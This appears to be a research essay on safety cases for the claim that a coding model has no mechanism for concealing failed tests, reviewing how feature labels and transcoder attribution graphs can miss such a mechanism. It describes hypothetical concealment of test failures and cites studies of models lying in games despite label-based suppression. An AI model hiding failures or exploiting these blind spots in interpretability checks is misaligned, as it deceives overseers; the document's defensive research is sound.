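Suppose one feature in the coding model is labelled "summaries of test output". The interpreter never examined this feature because the search terms did not match its label. The label scored 0.8 on held-out text, so the developer inferred that the label describes what the feature does. That useful claim, together with similar claims about the other labels, supports the sideclaim that the search would have found a concealment path. Suppose also that the rest of the case is in order, so every claim is true when the reviewer begins.

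The reviewer notices that a feature that removes failures from those summaries would be active on much the same passages and could get the same score. The score therefore hardly distinguishes a feature that hides failures from one that does not. The reviewer attaches an exploratory defeater to the step from the score to the useful claim: "This feature affects whether the model reports a failed test."

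Nobody has investigated the defeater yet, so its value is unsupported. It points to a step, so the claim above that step, that the label describes what the feature does, becomes unsupported too. The sideclaim about the search depends on this claim and also becomes unsupported, followed by every claim on the main line above, up to the top claim that the model has no mechanism for concealing failed tests. The measured claims stay true, because the label did score 0.8 and the interpreter did trace 380 runs.

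In all 400 runs with a failed test, the engineers now suppress the feature, then strengthen it, and each time count how often the model's closing message mentions the failure.

Suppose first that the model mentions failures less often when the engineers suppress the feature. The defeater is then true, because the feature affects reporting and the label omits this. But the feature helps the model report honestly, so the engineers have not found a concealment mechanism. The search still missed a feature it should have examined, and it may have missed others. The top claim should therefore be marked "unsupported" rather than "false".

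The opposite result would be much more serious. If the model mentioned failures more often with the feature suppressed, the feature would have been helping to hide them. Yet the defeater would have the same value as before, and the top claim would still be unsupported. For the argument to show that the top claim is false, the engineers would have to record this finding as an exact defeater of that claim.

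Now suppose that neither suppressing nor strengthening the feature changes how often the model mentions failures. The engineers add a second defeater, "This feature does not affect whether the model reports a failed test," and point it at the reviewer's defeater. They support it with the results of the experiment and a sideclaim that the interventions were strong enough to reveal an effect. The second defeater is exact and true, so the reviewer's defeater is false and has no effect. Every claim above the reviewer's defeater returns to true.

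| Claim | At the start | Defeater raised | Defeater sustained | Defeater refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's defeater: the feature affects whether the model reports a failed test | – | unsupported | true | false |
| The label scored 0.8 (measured claim) | true | true | true | true |
| The label describes what the feature does (useful claim) | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| The search would have found a concealment path (sideclaim) | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
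| The interpreter traced 380 runs and recorded no path (measured claim) | true | true | true | true |
| No path leads to a deleted test, a false pass or an omitted failure | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| The target model has no mechanism for concealing failed tests (top claim) | true | unsupported | unsupported | true |

The two middle columns differ only in the first row. A manager who looks only at the top claim cannot tell an unexamined defeater from one the engineers have confirmed. The engineers need to investigate the first kind, but the second requires them to change the argument and perhaps the model.

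A defeater of a defeater has to add something new. Bloomfield and colleagues warn against a cascade in which one party asserts a claim, another denies it, and the first denies the denial, which logically just restates the original claim. The engineers avoided this by bringing evidence from interventions, which the label score could not supply. The reviewer can still object, for instance by arguing that the engineers strengthened the feature too little to show an effect. This third defeater would make the engineers' defeater unsupported, then the reviewer's first defeater, and then the top claim again, until someone resolved the objection.

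After a refutation, the defeater and its argument can stay in the case as commentary, so that the next reviewer with the same doubt finds the answer. If the engineers confirm a defeater, they have to either repair the case and mark the defeater as addressed, or accept it openly as a residual doubt, with a justification. Here, the repair would be to examine the overlooked feature and widen the search. The rules treat an accepted doubt as false, so they can evaluate a top claim as true while known doubts remain in the argument beneath it.

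The experiment also resolved the objection for only one feature. If the reviewer had written "label scores do not show what features do", the defeater would have applied to every label in the search, and the engineers would have needed evidence about labels in general.

### Supporting a claim or refuting its opposite

Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0 both use defeaters, but their proponents disagree about how to structure the main argument. In a positive case, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, the developer supports the claim that the model has no concealment mechanism, and critics attach defeaters to it. In an eliminative case, the developer starts with the claim that the model does have such a mechanism and tries to refute every reason why that might be true. A writer can do this in Assurance 2.0 by attaching an exact defeater to the top claim and refuting it.

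Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, argue that positive cases invite confirmation bias. They cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved in its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork. A developer who already believes that the coding model is honest could accept a report of "nothing found" just as uncritically. Starting from the claim "the model conceals failures" at least forces the developer to write down how it might. Some industry experience supports this view. BlackBerry QNX, which had prepared conventional assurance cases for its operating system since 2010, used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification and had the impression that the method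 made the case more honest.

Bloomfield and Rushby take the danger of bias seriously and want developers to raise defeaters vigorously against their own case. But they prefer the finished argument to give reasons why the system is safe rather than show that it is not unsafe. The two are equivalent in classical logic but not in intuitionistic logic, which requires a direct proof of the positive claim. Bloomfield and Rushby share that preference informally, though they admit that positive cases do not fully live up to it. Most safety cases go through a list of hazards, and nobody can know that the list is complete, so the argument really shows that the developers know of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe.

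The eliminative method has the same difficulty more visibly. A positive case joins its subclaims with "and", because all of them must hold, while an eliminative case joins them with "or". For example, the model has a concealment mechanism if it has a path to a deleted test, or to a false pass, or to an omitted failure. One true item makes the claim true, but refuting all three does not make it false, because the mechanism might be of a fourth kind. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, such a list can therefore only make the claim above it true or leave it unsupported. To conclude that the claim is false, the developer needs a further argument that the list is exhaustive. Diemert and colleagues accept this point, writing that listing doubts only shifts the question from whether the subclaims support the claim to whether people have found all the doubts. They have also moved some way towards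 the positive approach. The original method did not allow subclaims to support a claim, but they now allow it because they found it useful in practice.

What remains in dispute is how much a developer gains by refuting a defeater. Diemert distinguishes three views:

- On the **eliminative** view, each refutation adds to belief in the claim, so a claim can reach full belief without any direct support.
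- On the **deductive** view, a refutation only gives back the belief that the defeater had taken away.
- On the **strict** view, a single unresolved defeater defeats the claim completely, however much other support it has.

The Assurance 2.0 rules resemble the deductive view once people have refuted a defeater, since the top claim in the example returned to true and rose no higher. While a defeater is open, the rules are nearly as severe as the strict view.

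The eliminative view is most likely to mislead when the claim is that a mechanism is absent, even though the method looks natural there because the claim is already a denial. A developer could answer ten objections to the interpreter's search without ever showing that the search can find a concealment mechanism. On the eliminative view, confidence would rise with each answer, while on the deductive view it would end where it began. The deductive view seems right here, because nobody has yet given a reason to think the search works. The developer needs that reason first, for example from a planted-mechanism test, and can then use defeaters to find out how much confidence the test result justifies.

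## Doubts about feature labels

A wrong label can mislead an interpreter that is searching for concealment. If a harmless feature has the label "hiding a problem from the user", the interpreter suppresses it, sees no change and moves on, so the mistake only uses some computing time and delays the safety claim. But if a feature that hides failures has a harmless label, such as "summaries of test output", the interpreter never examines it, and no later experiment reveals the mistake. A false claim that the mechanism is absent could then be accepted. The most serious doubts about labels are therefore those that could keep a harmful feature out of the search.

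### How software labels a feature and scores the label

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, traces automated labelling to OpenAI researchers who in 2023 had one language model describe a single neuron and another predict the neuron's activity from the description. Other groups soon applied the same steps to the features of sparse autoencoders.

Methods differ in which passages they show to the labelling model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows the labelling model up to ten passages on which the feature is most active and five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity, and the model then writes a one-sentence label. The study uses two language models to write labels, and each tests the other's.

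The original label score, the correlation between predicted and real activity, is called simulation:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²]

where *a* is the real activity, *p* is the prediction, a bar marks an average, and the sums run over all tokens in all passages. A score of 1 means that predictions and activity rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

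Detection is cheaper. The scoring model reads the label and a whole passage, and answers yes or no to whether the feature is active there. Two measures describe its answers:

precision = correct yeses / all yeses

recall = correct yeses / all passages on which the feature is active

Low precision suggests that the label is too broad, because it fits passages where the feature is inactive. Low recall suggests that the label is too narrow. Many studies report only accuracy on equal numbers of passages where the feature is active and inactive. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), a language model classified ten of each for 100 neurons. Its accuracy was 0.565 for neurons in a small conventional model and 0.866 for neurons in a model designed to be readable, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

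Each score for a feature label leaves something out. A simulation score can be high even if the scorer can predict only which passages activate a feature, not which tokens. Using OpenAI's 2023 data, Chen calculated that a predictor given only each passage's average activity would score 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token predictions scored 0.160.

Detection tests that use equal numbers of active and inactive passages overstate a label's precision, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a label fits 90% of the passages on which a feature is active and 5% of those on which it is inactive. With 100 passages of each kind, precision is 90/95, or 95%. But if the feature is active on only one passage in 1,000, then in 100,000 ordinary passages the label fits 90 active ones and 4,995 inactive ones, and precision falls below 2%.

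A good score may not depend on the label. Chen examined 1,001 stored scoring runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied language model. In these runs, language models judged whether marked tokens in a passage fitted the label, a variant of detection called fuzzing. The software cut most passages that activated the feature so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered yes whenever the middle token was marked averaged 97.9% correct across active and silent passages, against 83.8% for the language models. The runs did not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks in silent passages had been placed at random, the rule would still have scored 88.0%.

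There was little sign that the language models had used this shortcut, so the labels may well be informative. But we can't conclude that from the 83.8% score, because a rule that never reads the labels scores higher. Chen recommends comparing each score with that of the best label-free rule and with the score after shuffling labels among features. On ordinary text cut at random points, one scorer's correlation was 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. This is good evidence that the labels carry information, though a correlation of 0.331 suggests they are far from a complete account of the features.

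### Labels fitted to the strongest activations

A labelling model given mainly the strongest activations may describe only those. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that scores fell significantly when the test used random passages alone rather than a mix of random and top passages. In Chen's comparison, one scorer did better on the stored passages than on ordinary text for 44 of 49 features, although the two sets also differed in length and composition.

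Weak activations matter for the coding model because a feature's strongest activations may have nothing to do with code. For example, a feature might be very active on press releases that play down bad news and mildly active when the coding model plays down a failed test. A labelling model that saw only the press releases might label it "corporate announcements", and a search of the labels for failure or deception would miss it.

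In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) reduced this bias by dividing each feature's activations into 20 bands by strength and sampling 100 passages across them. They found this gave a more faithful picture of how features generally behave. But the best labels in their study came from top passages in a text collection almost 100 times larger, so broad sampling does not make up for a small collection.

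### Features that mean several things

A short label tends to give a feature only one meaning. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* identifies this as a common fault of automatic labels, along with being too broad.

To find out how many things activate a feature, Golimblevskaia and colleagues traced each activation back to the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to it, then grouped passages with similar contributors. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, features had an average of 1.05 groups in the first layer, 4.5 in layer 7, and about three in layers 12 and 21.

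Several of these groups can share one meaning, so the number of groups may overstate the number of meanings. One feature was active on passages that seemed to have little in common until the researchers isolated the words that triggered it and found that it responded to things the text had already mentioned. Still, a feature could be active for summarising test output in most runs and for leaving out failures in a few, and a label written from the most typical passages would describe only the summarising.

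### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

If a label is broader than its feature, the interpreter can rule out too much. For example, the interpreter might suppress a feature labelled "failed tests", see no change in the closing messages, and conclude that the model's representation of failed tests does not affect them. That conclusion does not follow if the feature responds to only one kind of failure.

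Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how common such features are without using labels. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether those activated it too. Of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were similar, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with passages that had activated it. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for passages that had activated the feature.

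One known cause is feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. A "maths" feature, for example, may not activate on algebra because an "algebra" feature does. Tian and colleagues also found that features in larger dictionaries were less reliable on average. The problem may be worse for rare features, which they could not test. They kept only 2,061 of 10,000 features, because they required each feature to have at least 15 activating passages in two million tokens and dropped features that stopped activating when the passages were shortened. A concealment feature that is active in only a few coding runs would not have passed this filter.

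An accurate label can also fit many features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 different labels among 722 features that experts had labelled by hand in two small models. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features, and 82.1% of features shared a label with at least one other. Some repetition is natural, since the same concept can appear in different layers and in both models. Shared labels don't harm a search for "deception", because it would open every feature with that label. But if 40 features share a harmless-sounding label such as "summaries of test output", one that removes failures from the summaries is easy to overlook.

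Ordinary detection cannot expose this, because two features with the same label and the same active passages get the same score. McCann proposes comparing each feature with its closest neighbours, the features most often active on the same text. The scoring model reads the label and two passages, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only the neighbour, and rates how well the label fits each. The score is the share of pairs in which the first passage rates higher, so 0.5 means the label does not distinguish the two features. With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much computation as one detection score. McCann has not yet tried it with a language model as the scorer, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes a similar test, using passages on which the feature is inactive but a related feature is active.

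Engineers can also create near misses by changing single words. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) suspect that some features thought to represent reasoning actually respond to words that often accompany it. They insert such words into other text to see whether the words alone activate the feature, and they use a language model to look for counterexamples. For a feature labelled "concealing a failure", engineers could insert the phrase "all tests pass" into reports where it is true. If the feature activates, it may be responding to the phrase rather than to concealment.

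### Labels that describe the input but not the effect

Nearly all automatic labels describe when a feature is active, but the writer of a safety case needs to know what the feature does. In one example from Golimblevskaia and colleagues, a feature was active on the word "on" and certain verbs, but its main effect was to make the model write phrases such as "based on". A label written from the input alone would leave out that effect.

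Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that the gap is one of principle. Let *H* be the target model's activations, *F*(*H*) the output of interest, such as the log-probability of an answer, and Δ(*H*) the change that an intervention makes to the activations. For small changes, the average effect is

α = E[Δ(*H*) · ∇*F*(*H*)]

Ordinary text gives values of *F* only at the activations it produces. Suppose the intervention pushes the activations in a direction in which they never vary on that text. Adding to *F* any multiple of the distance moved in that direction would leave every observation unchanged, but could give the intervention an effect of any size and either sign. No amount of activation data can therefore determine the intervention's effect, however well a label predicts activity.

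Engineers with access to the model can avoid the problem by computing the gradient ∇*F* directly. Guo and colleagues removed single features in four model–dictionary pairs and compared the results with two predictions. In the cases where removal had any effect, the gradient gave the right direction of change 91–97% of the time, while a linear predictor fitted to observed activity and output was right 17–35% of the time.

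*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on whether searching feature labels can find deception. The researchers had 38 language models play a game in which a player can win by lying about their team, and every model lied at least once. In one of Google's Gemma models, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were mostly inactive during the lies, although one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers searched the labels for deception and turned the matching features down as far as the software allowed, but the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model mentioning bananas, so the method can change what the model says.

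An interpreter that followed the same procedure would have found no feature controlling deception in a model that was lying. The labels may have been wrong, or the dictionary may have contained no feature for this kind of lie. The researchers ran between 2 and 30 games per model and call their results preliminary. Lying in a game may also work differently from hiding a failed test. Even so, the result undermines the inference that a model has no mechanism for deception because no labelled deception feature had an effect.

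### Features that are not the model's own

Even an accurate label may describe something the autoencoder created. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. In many settings, the label scores were similar to those for trained models.

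In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and instead held some parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. Label scores reached 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. The team also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some very rare. All four autoencoder designs tested accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost exclusively the most common features, whereas a concealment mechanism might well be rare.

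Poor settings are one reason for such failures. Whoever trains an autoencoder chooses its L0, the average number of features active on each token. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an autoencoder on it with an L0 of only five. The autoencoder learned mixtures of features that tend to occur together. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary with exactly the right features under the same limit. Training for good reconstruction therefore favors incorrect features when L0 is too low.

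Chanin and Garriga-Alonso check a dictionary's L0 by averaging |cos(*dᵢ*, *dⱼ*)| over all pairs of feature directions. This average rises when features contain pieces of one another. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the check suggested an L0 of around 200, and the features also classified text best at about that level. Many public dictionaries use an L0 below 100. The check is better at ruling out settings that are clearly too low than at finding the best one. In a dictionary with too low an L0, a feature labelled "summaries of test output" could contain part of a concealment mechanism that has no entry of its own.

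For a larger test, the same two researchers built *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a set of artificial activations with 16,384 known features, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. They measured how well each dictionary entry detected its closest true feature, using F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here recall means the share of a true feature's occurrences that the entry detects. The best autoencoders reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information. Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. A developer supporting a claim of absence should prefer recall, as long as L0 does not rise so far that the features mix again.

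The F1 figure also excludes most of the features a search could miss. The dictionaries had 4,096 entries, so at least 12,288 true features had no entry of their own. The researchers chose this size because real dictionaries are also thought to have fewer entries than a language model has features. In other respects the artificial data were easier than real data, since every feature was a single direction, as autoencoders assume.

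Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, approached the question with a statistical method for limiting false discoveries. The study took the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each it made a "knockoff", an artificial variable that mimics the feature's correlations with the other features but has no connection of its own to the task. A classifier then used features and knockoffs together to predict whether film reviews were positive. For each feature, *W* is the size of the classifier's weight on the feature minus the size of its weight on the knockoff. A useless feature is as likely to have a negative *W* as a positive one, so large negative values show how many large positive values to expect by chance. The study kept features with *W* at or above the smallest threshold *t* for which

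(1 + number of features with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of features with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

This left 129 features, of which no more than about 13 are expected to be false. Enkhbayar goes too far in concluding that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, because a feature for dates would fail a test about sentiment and could still be part of the model's computation. For a claim of absence, rejecting a relevant feature is the more important error, but the method only limits how many of the kept features are false. It also leaves the 32,256 less active features untested.

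Developers should not rely on small differences between published quality scores either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audits the standard set of tests for autoencoders and advises against using two of them. Scores on the others varied more than expected when the tests were repeated on the same autoencoder.

### Tests that could remove these doubts

| Defeater | Test and result that would refute it | Doubt that would remain |
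|---|---|---|
| The label fits only the strongest activations | The label predicts activity equally well on random passages from every level of strength, including runs with failed tests | The feature may behave differently in kinds of run that nobody sampled |
| The feature has several meanings | Separate labels for each group of passages turn out to agree | A rare meaning may not appear in any group |
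| The label is too broad or too narrow | The feature is active on new texts that fit the label and silent on near misses | The near misses cover only alternatives that someone thought of |
| The label omits the feature's effect | Suppressing and strengthening the feature changes the closing messages only as the label implies | Other features may do the same work and mask the effect |
| The feature is not the model's own | It reappears in dictionaries with other settings, and its effects are clearly larger than those of random directions | The mechanism may have no entry in any of the dictionaries |

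Interventions are the most informative of these tests, but a null result is hard to interpret. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that changing one feature rarely had much effect on the output, whichever labelling method they used, probably because the model has other routes to the same result. They suggest intervening on groups of features instead. Khera's *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* gives a way to test many features by comparing the model's output with and without each one and adding up the evidence. Researchers can stop at any point without raising the rate of false positives. Like the knockoff method, this protects against wrongly concluding that a feature matters, but the developer would still have to show that the test rarely misses a feature that does.

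A second label based on a different kind of evidence can expose mistakes that come from the choice of passages. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) generates labels from the feature's internal representation. Golimblevskaia and colleagues derive labels from the model's weights, by finding the words most strongly connected to a feature and checking that they activate it. This needs neither sample passages nor a language model to interpret them, but it produced checked labels for only 32.7% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B, because many features depend on context and not on particular words. Ordinary labels were also poor for the features where it failed. Concealment almost certainly depends on context, since the same words can be true of one test run and false of another. A second label is therefore least likely to be available for features related to concealment, where the developer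 most needs one.

### How label errors add up

Suppose that five features lie on the strongest links between a failed test and the coding model's closing message, and that the interpreter cleared all five because their labels sounded harmless. The argument needs every one of these labels to be right. If 2% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the five is wrong is

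1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, or 9.6%

Here, a small label error rate leads to a 9.6% chance that this part of the argument has lost its support. That figure is not the chance that the model is concealing failures, because most wrong labels belong to harmless features.

The 2% does not come from any of these studies either. As a rough comparison, 82 of the 1,347 well-scoring features that Tian and colleagues tested, or 6%, were active on no more than half of the texts they should have responded to. If the developer counted all of those features' labels as wrong, the chance of at least one error among five labels would be 27%. Most of the measurements also come from small, older models, and stronger labelling models may do better. A developer therefore has to measure the error rate on the target model, using features like the ones the argument depends on. The average error rate over the whole dictionary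 could be low because most features respond to particular words and are easy to label.

The assumption of independence matters more in some arguments than in others. If a single fault, such as a text sample with no failed tests, makes all five labels wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can drop to 2%, and under any assumption it cannot exceed 10%. Independence matters more when a concealment mechanism runs through five features and the search needs to recognise only one. The chance that all five labels are wrong is then about three in a billion if the errors are independent, but a shared fault could make it as high as 2%, in which case the extra features would add no protection.

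## Doubts about the replacement model

Even if every feature label is right, the interpreter has searched for concealment in the replacement model, while the developer's claim is about the target model. Applying the findings to the target model requires the sideclaim that any concealment there would appear as a path in the replacement model. To judge that sideclaim, a reviewer has to know what the software copies from the target model, what it approximates and what it leaves out.

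### From transcoders to an attribution graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built replacement models for two Anthropic models: a small research model with 18 layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their cross-layer transcoder takes the activations *x*ₖ that enter the MLP at layer *k* and calculates how active each feature is:

*a*ₖ = JumpReLU(*E*ₖ*x*ₖ)

Here *E*ₖ contains the patterns that the features detect, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The estimate of an MLP's output at layer *l* adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers contribute to it:

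*ŷ*ₗ = Σ *D*ₖₗ*a*ₖ, summed over all layers *k* ≤ *l*

where *D*ₖₗ contains what the features at layer *k* write to layer *l*. Training reduces the difference between *ŷ*ₗ and the true output *y*ₗ while keeping few features active. In the largest versions, the remaining error was about 11.5% for the research model and 21.7% for Haiku.

Engineers can use the trained transcoder in two ways. In the first, the global replacement model, they replace every MLP with the transcoder's estimates, while attention works as usual. This model runs on any input, but an error in one layer changes what the next layer receives, so errors can accumulate.

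The local replacement model matches the target exactly, but only on a single prompt. It reuses the attention patterns and scaling factors from the target's run on that prompt, and adds an error term, *y*ₗ − *ŷ*ₗ, at each layer and token. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The direct influence of a source *s* on a target *t* is the source's activation times an effective weight:

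*A*ₛₜ = *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ, with *w*ₛₜ = Σ *d*ₗᵀ*J*ₗ*e*ₜ

The sum runs over the layers between the two features. *d*ₗ is what the source feature writes at layer *l*, *J*ₗ describes how the network carries this forward with its attention patterns fixed, and *e*ₜ is the pattern that the target feature detects. Because *J*ₗ includes the attention patterns, the effective weight can differ from prompt to prompt. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also found that connections that are strong when computed from the model's weights alone do not always hold in context.

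A feature's total input is the sum of the contributions into it. Suppose, in a made-up case from the coding model, that a feature for reporting success becomes active when its input exceeds 1. In a run with a failed test, a feature for finished test runs has activation 4 and effective weight 0.5, so it contributes 2. A feature for failed tests has activation 3 and weight −1, so it contributes −3. The error terms contribute 2.5. The total is 1.5, so the success feature is active, as it is in the target model. Without the error terms, the total would be −1 and the success feature would be inactive. The graph is exact, but the reason the model reports success is in the error terms, which have no incoming links, so the trace stops there.

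To find the influence of one node on another along all paths, the software takes the absolute value of every link and rescales the links into each node so that they sum to 1. With these values in a matrix *N*, the total influence is

*B* = *N* + *N*² + *N*³ + … = (*I* − *N*)⁻¹ − *I*

where *I* is the identity matrix, *N* covers paths of one link, *N*² paths of two links, and so on. The software then prunes the graph. By default it keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold.

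Each graph explains one output token after one prompt. If the coding model's closing message has 50 tokens, 380 runs produce 19,000 possible graphs. The measured claim "the interpreter traced 380 runs" is therefore incomplete until the developer states which tokens it traced. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that an experienced person needs about two hours to read the graph for one prompt, which explains the appeal of an AI interpreter.

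### Equal outputs from different mechanisms

Olah (2025) explains in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a transcoder may predict an MLP's output well but calculate it differently, just as two sorting programs can return the same list by different methods. The article is an informal note on preliminary results, but its example is small enough to check by hand.

The target is a one-layer network that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. It treats every number separately, with the rule

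*y*ᵢ = ReLU(*x*ᵢ) + ReLU(−*x*ᵢ)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A transcoder trained on varied lists learns this rule. Olah then made one particular list, *p* = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognises *p* as a whole and outputs *p*:

*p* × ReLU(λ*p*·*x* − *b*)

where λ and *b* are learned numbers. The target network has no special treatment of *p*, so this feature describes a mechanism that does not exist. It forms because training penalises active features, and a single feature for *p* is cheaper than three separate ones.

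Olah warns that such a mechanism may behave differently away from the training data but does not measure how often this happens. Suppose, for example, that λ = 1, *b* = 2 and no other feature is active near *p*. The first three numbers of *p* sum to 3, so the feature outputs 3 − 2 = 1 in each of the three positions, which is correct. If the third number falls to 0.7, the sum is 2.7 and the feature outputs 0.7 in all three positions, but the correct output is 1, 1 and 0.7.

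This problem is likely to arise in the coding model's closing messages, because phrases such as "all tests passed" are common in software logs. A transcoder could learn such a phrase as a single feature. The graph would then trace the message back to a feature for that same message, regardless of how the target model actually chose it.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the target's Jacobian, which records how each output changes when each input changes slightly. Under the true rule, changing the third input affects only the third output, whereas with the memorised feature it affects all three. Adding this requirement removed the memorised feature from the toy model. Olah does not expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where unrelated features share neurons and blur the Jacobian.

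Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a hand-built two-layer network. The network takes four inputs and checks whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output for all 16 input combinations, but it never activated a feature in the second layer. Instead, eight features in the first layer acted as a lookup table from inputs to answer. A conventional transcoder, with separate features for each layer, recovered both steps.

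The researchers attribute this to the training penalty. Once a feature is active, letting it write to further layers adds little to the penalty, whereas activating another feature in a later layer adds much more. They found signs of the same effect in real models. When Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence with the word "sell", a graph from conventional transcoders shows general grammar plus some memorisation, while a graph from a cross-layer transcoder shows almost pure memorisation. They acknowledge that nobody knows which graph is right, because the true mechanism is unknown.

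A missing middle step could be decisive for a claim about concealment. If the coding model first represents a failed test and then suppresses any mention of it in a later layer, the graph might show a single step from the test log to a positive summary. An interpreter could easily mistake that for ordinary summarising.

Reconstruction error is a poor indicator of such problems. In *Sparse Transformer*, whose model has known internal units, a transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but its features' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones, or an angle of about 45 degrees.

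### How closely replacement models match their targets

The global replacement model gives the clearest test, because it has no error terms to make its output match the original model's. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest global replacement model for the research model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. To exclude easy cases, they counted only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. By contrast, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for Qwen-3 0.6B, a small open model, on the study's own task prompts.

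The figures differ partly because the prompts differ, so a developer cannot reuse either one. Barez and colleagues add that researchers have mostly measured fidelity on small models and short texts like those in the transcoder's training data, and that fidelity is lower for complex reasoning than for factual recall. They recommend checking fidelity on the target model and task.

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* also shows how people can overinterpret high agreement. The paper reports no circuits of a certain kind in the smallest model and cites the 98.7% agreement to rule out a poor transcoder as the reason. But a transcoder can predict the right token by a different route, as the lookup table did, so the missing circuits could still be an artefact of the transcoder. The developer of the coding model would make the same mistake by inferring from high agreement that the graph shows every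 mechanism.

Agreement on the top token also ignores changes in the other tokens' probabilities. KL divergence includes those changes and is zero when two models give every token the same probability. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses it to compare transcoders with versions of the original model that keep only some of its neurons active. The transcoders' layer-by-layer reconstruction error was within the range of those versions, but their KL divergence from the original was substantially higher when the whole replacement model ran. Low reconstruction error at each layer therefore does not guarantee that the whole replacement model will closely match the original.

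The local replacement model always agrees with the original model, so the informative measure is how much influence passes through its error terms. Researchers use two scores to assess this. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms, averaged across nodes with more weight on influential ones. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt without passing through an error term. If features supply 90% of the input at each of three steps, completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73.

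In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph from the research model had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence began in error terms. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an extreme result on ten prompts, where the KL divergence from the original model was 0.0014 with error terms and 46.96 without them. The paper presents this as proof that a graph needs error terms, but the result equally shows how little the graph's features explained on their own.

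A replacement model can score well on average and still fit poorly where the underlying model has changed. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model, then traced the edited model with a transcoder trained on the unedited version. On prompts about the edited fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about neighbouring facts. Training the transcoder further on general text did not reverse the drop in scores on the edited fact.

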